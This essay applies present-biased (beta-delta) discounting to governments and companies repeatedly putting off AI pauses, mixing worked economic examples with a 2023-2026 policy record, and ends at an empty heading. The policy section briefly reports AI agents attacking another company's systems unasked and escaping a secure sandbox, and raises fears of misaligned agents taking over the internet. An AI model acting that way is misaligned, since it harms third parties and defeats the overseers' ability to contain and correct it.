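# Quasi-hyperbolic discounting and the repeated deferral of AI pauses

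## What a deferred AI pause is, and how present-biased discounting works

A deferred AI pause is a slowdown in AI development that a government or company endorses for a later date and then puts off when that date comes. The promise usually depends on a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability at which a safeguard, slowdown or halt should begin. Suppose officials agree this year that once an AI system can do most of an AI researcher's work unaided, developers must stop training stronger ones for six months. Two years later, a system reaches that level. The officials have learned nothing that weakens the case for stopping, but they now prefer to stop at the next threshold. Governments and developers made and put off promises of roughly this kind between 2023 and 2026.

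The promises concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models and the ones in training that would surpass them. A pause halts work on making such models more capable for a limited time. Pacing slows that work without halting it, for instance by capping the computing power a developer may add each year. Either way, the drawbacks come early. Developers lose revenue from the start, expensive chips stand idle, and rivals who have not stopped catch up. The benefits come later, chiefly time to test the models and a lower chance of a serious accident, and much of the benefit is harm that does not happen.

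When people approve such a trade in advance and refuse it on the day, economists typically attribute the refusal to present bias, the tendency at any given moment to give immediate costs and benefits extra weight over all later ones. Economists developed the theory while studying saving, dieting and overdue paperwork. Its founding papers do not discuss AI, so any pause in the examples is an illustration with invented numbers.

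### Discounting at a constant rate

The older model of how people weigh the future is exponential discounting. A planner multiplies a payoff t periods away by δᵗ, where δ (delta) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a benefit of 100 counts as 90 one period away and 81 two periods away. Each further period of delay reduces the remaining value by 10%.

A constant discount rate keeps plans stable. For example, suppose a pause costs 10 when it starts and brings a benefit of 12 one period later. At the start date, a planner with δ at 0.9 values it at 0.9 × 12 − 10 = +0.8. Ten periods earlier, the same planner values it at about +0.28, because the cost and the benefit are both multiplied by a further 0.9¹⁰. The delay shrinks the pause's value but doesn't change its sign, so a planner who favours the pause in advance will still favour it when it is due to start.

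*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) considers a person who chooses the best plan for future spending and is free to reconsider it later, with every expectation about tastes and means borne out. Strotz proved that if the discount depends on how far off a date is, the person will in general keep to the plan only if the discount rate is constant. He gives the example of someone deciding in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. At a constant rate, the two years carry the same relative weight in 1956 as they will in 1957, so the person confirms the plan when 1957 comes. If the rate is not constant, the relative weights shift as the dates approach.

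The condition about distance matters because people can also value a date for reasons other than its nearness. Strotz might look forward to champagne on September 26 because the day is near or because it is his birthday, and only the nearness changes as the weeks pass. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, make the general point that a planner can discount at uneven rates and stay consistent, as long as the relative weight on each date stays the same as time passes. A government that wants a pause in a particular year, for reasons tied to that year, is therefore not necessarily inconsistent.

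### The beta-delta formula

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, also called beta-delta discounting, adds one parameter to the exponential model. If uₜ is the satisfaction a planner gets in period t, the planner at that date maximises

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

The weights from the present onward are therefore 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Delta works as before. Beta, also between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of every future period once, by the same proportion. When β = 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. When β = 0.7 and δ = 1, the weights are 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, so they drop steeply between now and the next period and then stay constant.

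Strotz had already drawn a discount curve that overvalues the near future, and he connected it with the familiar sentence that begins "I resolve, starting next". *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) introduced the two-parameter version to study generations rather than individuals. In a passage quoted in *Perfect and total altruism across the generations* (Fels and Zeckhauser, 2008), it used the term "perfect altruism" for a generation that weighs itself against its successor just as it would weigh any later generation against the next. Beta below 1 describes a generation that falls short of that standard. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2015) read the model as describing governments that favour current over future consumption, which is closer to AI policy than the model's later use in studies of gym memberships.

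Psychologists had found that animals, and later people, discount roughly hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and more gently over longer ones. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson used the Phelps and Pollak weights as a tractable approximation of that curve, applied them to a single person's conflicts over time, and coined the name "quasi-hyperbolic". He gives the example of someone who plans this year to start saving aggressively next year, but when next year comes wants to put it off for another year.

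The best-known illustration comes from O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), in which people choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that virtually everyone asked on February 1 would choose the seven hours, but that on April 1 most people would put the work off, even though waiting adds an hour. The formula reproduces this switch. With β at 0.7 and δ at 1, the choice in February is between 4.9 and 5.6 discounted hours, so people prefer the earlier date. On April 1 the seven hours are no longer discounted, while the eight hours still count as 5.6, so people prefer to wait.

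That example is hypothetical, but people behave this way in the laboratory too. Ericson and Laibson describe a 1998 study in which Read and van Leeuwen offered participants a choice of snacks for delivery a week later, then unexpectedly let them choose again on the day. Among those who made both choices soon after lunch, 26 per cent picked an unhealthy snack in advance and 70 per cent picked one on the day. Ericson and Laibson point out that beta below 1 is one of several possible explanations. A person with stable preferences could make the same switch because they find it unpleasant to resist a chocolate bar within reach.

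### One pause, seen from two dates

Return to the pause that costs 10 at once and brings 12 a period later, and give the planner a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1. One period before the threshold, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, and beta marks down both:

0.7 × (12 − 10) = +1.4

The planner endorses the pause. When the threshold arrives, the cost is immediate and only the benefit is still to come:

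0.7 × 12 − 10 = 8.4 − 10 = −1.6

Now the planner rejects it. The benefit still counts as 8.4, but the cost, which counted as 7 when it was in the future, now counts as 10. This is a preference reversal, in which the planner prefers a costly act at a future date but rejects it when that date comes, with no relevant new information.

For a pause with cost C and a benefit B one period later, the planner approves in advance if C is less than δB and goes through with it on the day if C is less than βδB. The planner therefore reverses the decision when C lies between βδB and δB. Ericson and Laibson derive the same condition, with δ set to 1, for a person deciding whether to exercise or take a nap. In the pause example, the reversal occurs at costs between 8.4 and 12. A planner who faced a cost of 8 would pause as promised, and one who faced a cost of 13 would never have promised. If the cost is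 fixed at 10 and the benefit varies, the pause goes ahead despite the bias when the benefit is above roughly 14.3. Present bias of this size therefore prevents pauses whose benefits modestly exceed their costs, but it cannot explain why a government would put off a pause that it believed would avert a loss many times the cost.

The result also depends on when people feel the cost. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) stress in *Present Bias* that discounting applies to satisfaction and hardship. People may feel these at a different time from when money changes hands. If the officials who decide on a pause feel industry's anger that same week, the cost is immediate even if the lost revenue appears in next year's accounts. If they would feel nothing until later, beta reduces the weight on both the cost and the benefit, and the reversal disappears.

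Ericson and Laibson collect estimates of beta that vary widely around the 0.7 used in the example. The estimate was 0.52 for thirsty volunteers choosing between squirts of juice now and a few minutes later, 0.89 in a study of unpleasant work, and 0.5 in a model of household saving and borrowing. This variation matters because the planner's preference reverses only if beta is below 10/12, or about 0.83. A planner with a beta of 0.89 would value the pause at +0.68 when the time came and carry it out. These estimates also describe individuals. Why a government would behave as if it had a beta is a separate question that involves elections and turnover in office.

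### Why plain impatience does not produce the pattern

The term "short-termist" can describe any government that will not accept a burden today, whether it has a low beta or a low delta. These two kinds of government can act exactly alike on the day of the threshold.

| Planner | Value one period before | Value on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Patient (β = 1, δ = 1) | +2 | +2 |
| Present-biased (β = 0.7, δ = 1) | +1.4 | −1.6 |
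| Merely impatient (β = 1, δ = 0.7) | −1.12 | −1.6 |

The present-biased planner and the impatient planner both reject the pause when it falls due, and by the same margin, but only the present-biased planner favoured it beforehand. The impatient planner thinks a benefit of 12 is not worth a cost of 10 one period earlier, however far off both are. If such a planner promises a later pause anyway, it must be for some other reason, perhaps because the promise was popular. Refusals alone therefore cannot establish a low beta without evidence that the planner sincerely endorsed the pause beforehand.

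A further problem with a low δ is that the discounting compounds. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in their 2015 article, consider a man who cares 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow. If he discounted exponentially, he would value next year at about 2.6 per cent of today, which they regard as plainly false of anyone. Any noticeable impatience over short delays must therefore come from something other than δ. For the planners in the table, a δ of 0.7 would leave a benefit ten periods away with less than 3 per cent of its value, and a government that discounted this steeply would be unlikely to build a power station. If instead β is 0.7 and δ is 1, the benefit keeps 70 per cent of its value, so a government can plan decades ahead in earnest and still balk at whatever is due this month.

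### Whether the planner sees it coming

Beta describes a planner's current preferences, but not what the planner expects to want later. Economists treat the decision-maker at each date as a separate "self" who controls only the present choice and has to guess what later selves will choose.

A naive planner is present-biased but believes that its later decisions will not be. One period before the threshold, it expects the pause to be worth 12 − 10 = +2 when the threshold arrives, and so expects the pause to happen. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts its later bias and the resulting value of −1.6, so it knows that the promise to pause will fail unless something enforces it. A partially naive planner foresees some bias but underestimates it. Economists write the believed value of beta as β̂ ("beta-hat"), which for this planner lies between the true beta and 1. With a true beta of 0.7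 and a β̂ of 0.9, the planner expects the pause to be worth 0.9 × 12 − 10 = +0.8 on the day, so it wrongly expects the pause to happen.

O'Donoghue and Rabin saw signs of both extremes in ordinary life. People join Christmas clubs, savings schemes that lock money away until December, and nobody who trusted their own future restraint would want the lock. People also repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting that they will manage it tomorrow. The distinction has large consequences when a planner can put off the same task repeatedly, because a naive planner may defer it many times and be surprised each time.

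### Whose judgement counts

Whether a deferral counts as a mistake depends on the standpoint from which it is judged, because the planner's successive selves disagree. The usual standard is the long-run view, which sets beta to 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin represent it with a fictitious earlier period in which the person has nothing to decide and weighs all later periods equally. By this standard, the pause is worth 12 − 10 = +2, so a planner who drops it loses 2. O'Donoghue and Rabin defend the standard as what a fully informed person would now wish for their own future conduct.

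The main alternative is the Pareto criterion, which is harder to satisfy because it ranks one course above another only if no self considers itself worse off under it. In the pause example, the self before the threshold gains 1.4, the self who must act loses 1.6, and the self who comes after gains 12 at no further cost. Two of the three selves favour the pause, but the criterion does not rank it above deferral because the self who must act loses. O'Donoghue and Rabin objected that a single dissenting self can block a comparison that nearly all the others find easy. In 2015 they still acknowledged that economists had no agreed criterion, though they reported that the two approaches often lead to the same conclusion and guessed that the long-run view would prevail. Ericson and Laibson are more cautious and prefer the term "present-focused" for the wider family of such preferences, because "bias"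 assumes that the behaviour is an error.

Strotz went further. He described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compared the problem to a family of brothers in which the eldest always divides the yearly income of an estate, and everyone knows that he will die next and the next brother will take over. He could find no neutral way to say what such a family wants. His practical advice was to trust people's choices about future dates as long as none of those dates is close. This is close to the long-run view, and would favour the officials who set a threshold over the officials who reach it. But successive governments are more like the brothers than like one dieter on two evenings, because they are different people, and voters may have elected the later ones precisely to decide differently. The long-run view gives a reason to think the deferral is harmful, but it doesn't settle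 whether the earlier government had any right to decide for the later one.

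## AI slowdowns promised and put off, 2023 to 2026

The governments in this record promised laws, duties and definitions that would later constrain AI developers, sometimes with a fixed date. None promised to pause AI development at a stated capability threshold. The closest match to the pause in the worked example came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which promised in writing to stop if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. This section reports the reasons that ministers and executives gave. Whether any of these deferrals was a preference reversal depends on what else had changed between the promise and the decision.

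### Britain's frontier AI law

The Labour Party's manifesto for the British general election of July 2024 promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful AI models, according to the law firm Harbottle & Lewis in *The King's Speech and the AI Bill*. Companies were then following a voluntary code. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after Labour won, told the BBC that the party would replace it with a "statutory code" requiring them to share safety test data with the government, the business site Verdict reported.

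In the King's Speech on 17 July 2024, the new UK government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. Euronews (2024) noted that many observers had expected a bill, but the speech did not include one. The pledge set no date or capability level for action, so it never fell due.

In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill by at least a year. Ministers said they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Keir Starmer's government never introduced one, and the plans lapsed.

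Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister in 2026, abolished the technology department that Kyle had run. By September ministers admitted that parts of it still had no department to move to, according to Koopman (2026) in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. That month more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human abilities and might escape human control. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

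The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which falls well short of a ban. Narayan's argument also covered only models built in Britain, while the 2024 pledge had grown out of worry about the most powerful models in general, nearly all of them foreign. In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026),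 Narayan said the government would legislate "wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone.

The closest thing to the promised law came a week after that speech, on 19 October, when ministers tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill sets security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. It was already late, and the government had carried it over into a new session of Parliament in May 2026, according to *Cyber security* (2026) by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

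Critics thought the clause reached much further. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. A foreign developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre relies on its model. Smith objected that Parliament would have almost no time to examine the clause. She also warned that such regulatory friction reduces Britain's access to new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain compared with the United States.

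Even on Smith's reading, the clause gives ministers powers to inspect and test. It would not limit how fast anyone trains a model, and much of its content is left to the secondary legislation. Business Quarter reported in *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November.

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might be approaching a tipping point, after which it could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out his proposals. Britain would use its 2027 chairmanship of the G20 group of large economies to seek agreement on four guardrails, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. At home, the government had put another £500 million into testing frontier models, cyber defences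 and protecting public services. It would also pass the cyber bill, but the announcement included no frontier AI law.

Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the most advanced models, and that no country could pass one on its own. He added that much of the race was between the United States and China. He also opposed a legal duty to test models independently before release, which he thought would be counter-productive. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, also reported that officials worried a new regulator could end the early access to American systems held by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quoted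 Reynolds as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

The Labour MP Liam Byrne disagreed, arguing that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds's reported reasons concerned access and competition. He did not argue that the danger was smaller than Labour had believed in 2024, and the prime minister had just described it as huge. Britain already depended on foreign models when Labour wrote its manifesto, since the country had no leading general-purpose developer of its own.

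### The European Union's high-risk rules

The European Union, unlike Britain, passed a law with deadlines. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. For "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and policing, companies must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

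In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both deadlines, saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It moved the first deadline by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

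The Commission's reason for the delay, that standards were missing, was practical, and companies had complained about the same problem. But writing those standards was part of preparing for the law, so a delay in one task became the reason for delaying the next. The case is also quite different from an AI pause, because the high-risk duties govern how organisations use AI in sensitive settings. A developer could have met all of them while training increasingly strong models at full speed.

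### Thresholds promised at Seoul

Any agreement between states to slow down at a capability threshold must define the threshold. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed in the Seoul Ministerial Statement to identify the points at which a frontier model would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. The abilities they had in mind included helping a terrorist group to acquire chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. They aimed to develop proposals in time for the next summit, in Paris.

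The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no agreed thresholds. Its closing declaration dealt mainly with making AI open, inclusive and sustainable, and the signatories did not explain in it why the earlier work had yielded nothing they could adopt. The United States and Britain declined to sign. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. Those statements explain the two refusals to sign better than they explain the lack of thresholds. The Seoul text had expressed an aim, not an obligation, so the governments could miss the date without breaking any rule.

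Companies had also made a promise at Seoul, and theirs was more concrete. Sixteen agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, to state in them which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. Many did publish a framework, Meta about a week before the summit. The companies had therefore set the thresholds that existed after Paris themselves, and could change them.

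### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's pause commitment

The best-known call for an AI pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The leading developers carried on, and governments did not intervene. The letter was the origin of the demand for a pause, but the episode does not count as a deferral because nobody who could have carried out the pause had endorsed it beforehand.

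Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, later defended the refusal to pause. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Researchers would therefore have had little to study in the months they gained. He compared studying those models to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

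Six months after the letter, Anthropic made a conditional promise of its own in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. If a model passed a certain capability level, for instance by being able to help someone create a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called these numbered sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. If its models advanced faster than it could put the required safeguards in place, it would temporarily stop training more powerful ones.

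Anthropic kept the first part of the promise that came due. In May 2025 it activated the third level of safeguards for the relevant models, including classifiers that block dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons. It had deliberately left the fourth level and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood more capable models.

In February 2026 Anthropic instead replaced the scheme in version 3.0 of its policy. The company gave three reasons, the first being that it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not establish that the risk was high. Slower studies, including a large laboratory trial, were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

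The second reason was that Anthropic had hoped governments would respond as thresholds approached, but found that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state-backed hackers was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

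Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The ambitious scheme linking capabilities to safeguards is now one of the recommendations. The company's own plans appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals such as unconventional research into information security and better methods of attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic describes these as public goals that it will grade itself on, "rather than being hard commitments". It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances.

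Anthropic says it changed the terms before it reached the higher levels, so it was not refusing to meet requirements already in force. The burdensome ones still lay ahead. Anthropic stood to gain from easier terms, but its third reason can be checked and is supported by RAND's judgement, whereas its second describes a risk that anyone could have foreseen in 2023.

### From pausing to pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for something milder than a pause. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

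The signatories asked the United States government to support international work on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down because each company and country was under heavy competitive pressure not to do so alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet or name a threshold at which anyone should. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing mechanisms for pacing development voluntarily, before the government became involved.

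Amodei went further in September, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He said he was persuaded because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group, just as badly aligned with human intentions, could take over the entire internet. He thought that slowing down by even a year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

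He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they have. His plan had three steps. Anthropic immediately committed to the first, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The other two steps, which would slow development, depended on other parties. The second, common limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, would need government support, partly because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. The third was to try to reach agreement with authoritarian states.

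In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined principles for a law, including audits, mandatory risk assessments, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that the technology can be built safely. He added in parentheses that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that the technology could not be built safely. Like the 2023 promise to pause, this one is conditional, but it depends on the company's own belief, whereas the earlier policy depended on capabilities that the company would test for.

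Jaan Tallinn, who holds a stake in Anthropic, disagreed with him. Constantin reported that Tallinn said on the same BBC programme as Reynolds that AI training should pause.

### Promises that took effect on time

Governments and companies don't always defer, and several commitments from the same years took effect on schedule. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, took effect in January 2026.

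The Digital Omnibus postponed Europe's high-risk duties by more than a year, but it also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to produce sexual images of people without their consent. The ban began to apply within about four months, on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

Companies have also sometimes acted on time. Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards in 2025, and by November 2026 it had begun working with embedded evaluators, two months after Amodei promised it would. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from autumn 2026, encouraged similar steps elsewhere.

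These measures required less of developers than a slowdown would. Publishing a framework takes staff time, and Anthropic reported that it had introduced its 2025 safeguards at reasonable cost to the business. None of the measures that took effect on time required a company to train its models more slowly. They show that AI commitments with deadlines can be met on time, but not whether an expensive one would be.

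A list of broken promises would also leave out the pauses that did happen. Fortune reported on 26 September 2026 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped a secure "sandbox", an environment meant to keep them isolated. The company was responding to an event that had already occurred, so it did not have to decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, the question that Anthropic had found hard to answer.

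## The naive planner: why the pause is always left to the next threshold

A government that doesn't pause at one capability threshold can still pause at the next, so officials who defer a pause rarely think they are abandoning it. A present-biased planner endorses pausing at a future threshold but rejects the pause when that threshold arrives. If there is a series of thresholds, a naive planner can repeat this reversal at each one while sincerely intending to pause at the next.

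The economist George Akerlof introduced the problem with a story about himself. While living abroad, he meant to send a box of clothes to his friend Joseph Stiglitz in the United States. According to The New Yorker, he decided every morning for more than eight months to send it the next morning, and he sent it only when another friend was shipping things home.

Akerlof's *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991) models such decisions as a series of small errors whose combined effect can be large. His examples include saving, drug abuse, politics and bureaucracies. Fischer's *Read This Paper Later* (1999) explains that today's effort is vivid and tomorrow's is vague, which adds a "salience cost" to acting today. Fischer notes that this alone cannot produce endless delay, because someone who knew they would feel the same every morning would act at once. The person must also be wrong about what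 they will do later. Akerlof did not write in terms of present bias, but O'Donoghue and Rabin credit him as the first to think seriously about what naivety implies.

### The same comparison at every threshold

The following numbers are invented to show how the delay works. Suppose a government loses 10 whenever it pauses, and each threshold it passes without pausing adds an expected later loss of 1. The planner is naive, with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1.

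At the first threshold, pausing immediately costs 10. Pausing at the next threshold would cost 10 plus the extra loss of 1, but all of that lies in the future, so beta reduces it:

0.7 × (10 + 1) = 7.7

The planner waits, intending to pause at the next threshold. It does not plan to wait longer, since pausing two thresholds from now would seem to cost 0.7 × 12 = 8.4. It expects to pause next time because it believes it will then be free of present bias and will choose a cost of 10 over a cost of 11. When the next threshold arrives, however, the 10 is immediate again and waiting again seems to cost 7.7, so the planner waits once more. This repeats at every threshold, and the planner never pauses. A planner with a β of 1 compares 10 with 11 at the first threshold and pauses there.

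The naive planner would reject this outcome if it had to agree to the whole delay at once. At the first threshold it would accept a delay of four thresholds, with a perceived loss of 0.7 × 14 = 9.8, but not a delay of five, with a perceived loss of 10.5. It ends up with a far longer delay than it would accept because it agrees to only one more threshold at a time.

### The condition for endless delay

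To generalise the example, write C for the cost of pausing and h for the loss that each missed threshold adds. With δ at 1, the naive planner waits if

β(C + h) < C

Subtracting βC from both sides and dividing by β gives

h < C(1 − β)/β

With C at 10 and β at 0.7, the right-hand side is 10 × 0.3/0.7, or about 4.29. The planner waits at every threshold if the loss per threshold is lower than that, and pauses at the first if it is higher.

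*Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Sarver, 2024) derives the same bound for a task whose cost stays constant while its benefit shrinks with each delay. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) allows for ordinary discounting as well. In its model, a task costs c once and yields a benefit v in every later period. A fully naive person does the task only if v/c is at least (1 − βδ)/(βδ), which matches the bound above when δ is 1. A lower δ raises the bound, so ordinary impatience makes endless delay more likely.

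The total benefit of pausing does not appear in the condition. The planner compares the immediate cost of pausing with the loss from one short delay, so it can forever defer a pause that would eventually save 100 if each delay loses only 1. Even a weak bias is enough, because solving the condition for β shows that the planner delays whenever β is below C/(C + h), which is 10/11, or about 0.91, in the example. A planner with a β of 0.89 would go through with the one-off pause that has a cost of 10 and a benefit of 12. If it can always pause later, the same planner never pauses, because 0.89 × 11 is 9.79, which is less than the cost of 10.

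### Severe losses from a slight bias

Each delay looks to the planner like a gain of 2.3, the difference between 10 and 7.7, but by the long-run standard it loses 1. After ten thresholds the planner has lost 10, as much as it would have lost by pausing, and it still has not paused. After thirty it has lost 30.

A weaker bias slows the accumulation but doesn't stop it. If β is 0.99 and each missed threshold costs 0.1, waiting seems to cost 0.99 × 10.1 = 9.999. This is slightly less than the cost of 10 for pausing now, so the planner waits every time.

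In their 1999 article, O'Donoghue and Rabin proved a general version of this result. If neither the cost nor the benefit of a task can exceed X, the worst possible mistake loses 2X, because the person could have had a benefit of X at no cost and instead incurs a cost of X for no benefit. For any β below 1, however close to 1, some schedule of costs and benefits makes a naive person's loss arbitrarily close to 2X. Sarver constructs such a schedule by gradually raising the cost to X and then gradually lowering the benefit to zero, with each step small enough that the person accepts another delay. For people who foresee their bias, the possible loss shrinks to zero as β approaches 1.

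The theorem shows that even a slightly biased planner can come to great harm in the worst case, so great damage from a government's deferrals does not prove that its bias is strong. It does not show that slightly biased planners usually come to such harm.

### Holding out for a better pause

Officials usually choose what kind of pause to adopt as well as when to begin it. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that adding a better option can stop a naive person from doing anything. The person chooses a task by its long-run net benefit, but decides whether to do it today by weighing its immediate burden against the loss from a short delay. The person can therefore choose the better task and put it off every day.

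They illustrate this with someone who has $10,000 to save for thirty years in an account paying 1 per cent. Moving the money to an account paying 6 per cent is easy, but because retirement matters so much, the person decides to look for one paying 6.2 per cent. They may put off that search for years while the money earns 1 per cent. Compounded over thirty years, $10,000 would grow to about $13,500 at 1 per cent, $57,000 at 6 per cent and $61,000 at 6.2 per cent, so the person risks losing more than $40,000 to gain less than $4,000.

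The same thing can happen with two kinds of AI pause, again with invented numbers. An adequate national pause costs 2 and prevents a loss of 1 per threshold. If it is the only option, a naive planner with a β of 0.7 adopts it immediately, because waiting until the next threshold seems to cost 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Suppose the planner can instead choose an ideal pause, international and verified, that costs 10 and prevents a loss of 3 per threshold. With ten thresholds ahead, the ideal pause prevents a loss of 30 at a cost of 10, while the adequate one prevents a loss of 10 at a cost of 2. The planner therefore prefers the ideal pause. But postponing it to the next threshold seems to cost 0.7 × 13 = 9.1, which is less than 10, so the planner waits and adopts neither pause as long as enough thresholds lie ahead.

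O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that a person can do only one of the tasks, whereas a government could adopt the adequate pause first and replace it later. That freedom would not help in this example, because the planner expects to adopt the ideal pause at the next threshold. It therefore expects the adequate pause to prevent a loss of only 1 before becoming redundant, which does not justify an immediate cost of 2.

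British ministers put off a frontier AI bill in favour of a broader one that never appeared. The delay fits this result, but the record would look the same if they had lost interest in both bills.

Higher stakes can make this kind of delay worse. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example in which β is 0.6 and δ is 0.8. One task costs nothing and yields 11 per period, and the other costs 40 and yields 20. A naive person does the free task immediately. If both benefits double, the person plans to do the costly task but never does it. If the benefits double again, the person does the costly task immediately. Similarly, a government that would have taken a modest precaution could, as the danger grows, plan an ambitious one instead and take neither. It would then act only once the danger had grown enough to justify taking the ambitious precaution immediately.

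### Cheap steps now, costly steps later

Many precautions come in stages, and a naive planner may finish some of the stages. In *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) studied projects that take effort to start and more effort to finish, with no benefit until they are complete. They found that people are most likely to put off the stage that takes the most effort. If that stage comes last, a naive person may start the project and never finish it, which is worse than never starting.

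In the repeated-delay example, where each threshold of delay costs 1, a planner with a β of 0.7 will do a stage immediately if it costs less than about 2.33 and put it off forever if it costs more. If preparations for a pause cost 2 and the halt itself costs 8, the planner makes the preparations but never calls the halt. This resembles the record from 2023 to 2026, in which the measures that took effect on time did not change the pace of training. Low-cost measures are easier to carry out on any theory, but the naive model adds that the people who took them sincerely expected to take the high-cost ones too.

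O'Donoghue and Rabin also found that when people can choose how to divide the work, the same bias leads them to leave as much as possible for the end. An even division makes procrastination least likely. If a government could split the cost of 10 into five steps of 2, the planner in the example would take each step when it came due, because postponing it would seem to cost 2.1 instead of 2. A naive planner may therefore follow through on pacing even though it would keep deferring a pause, provided that the slowdown can be divided and no single step causes most of the disruption.

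### When pausing grows costlier

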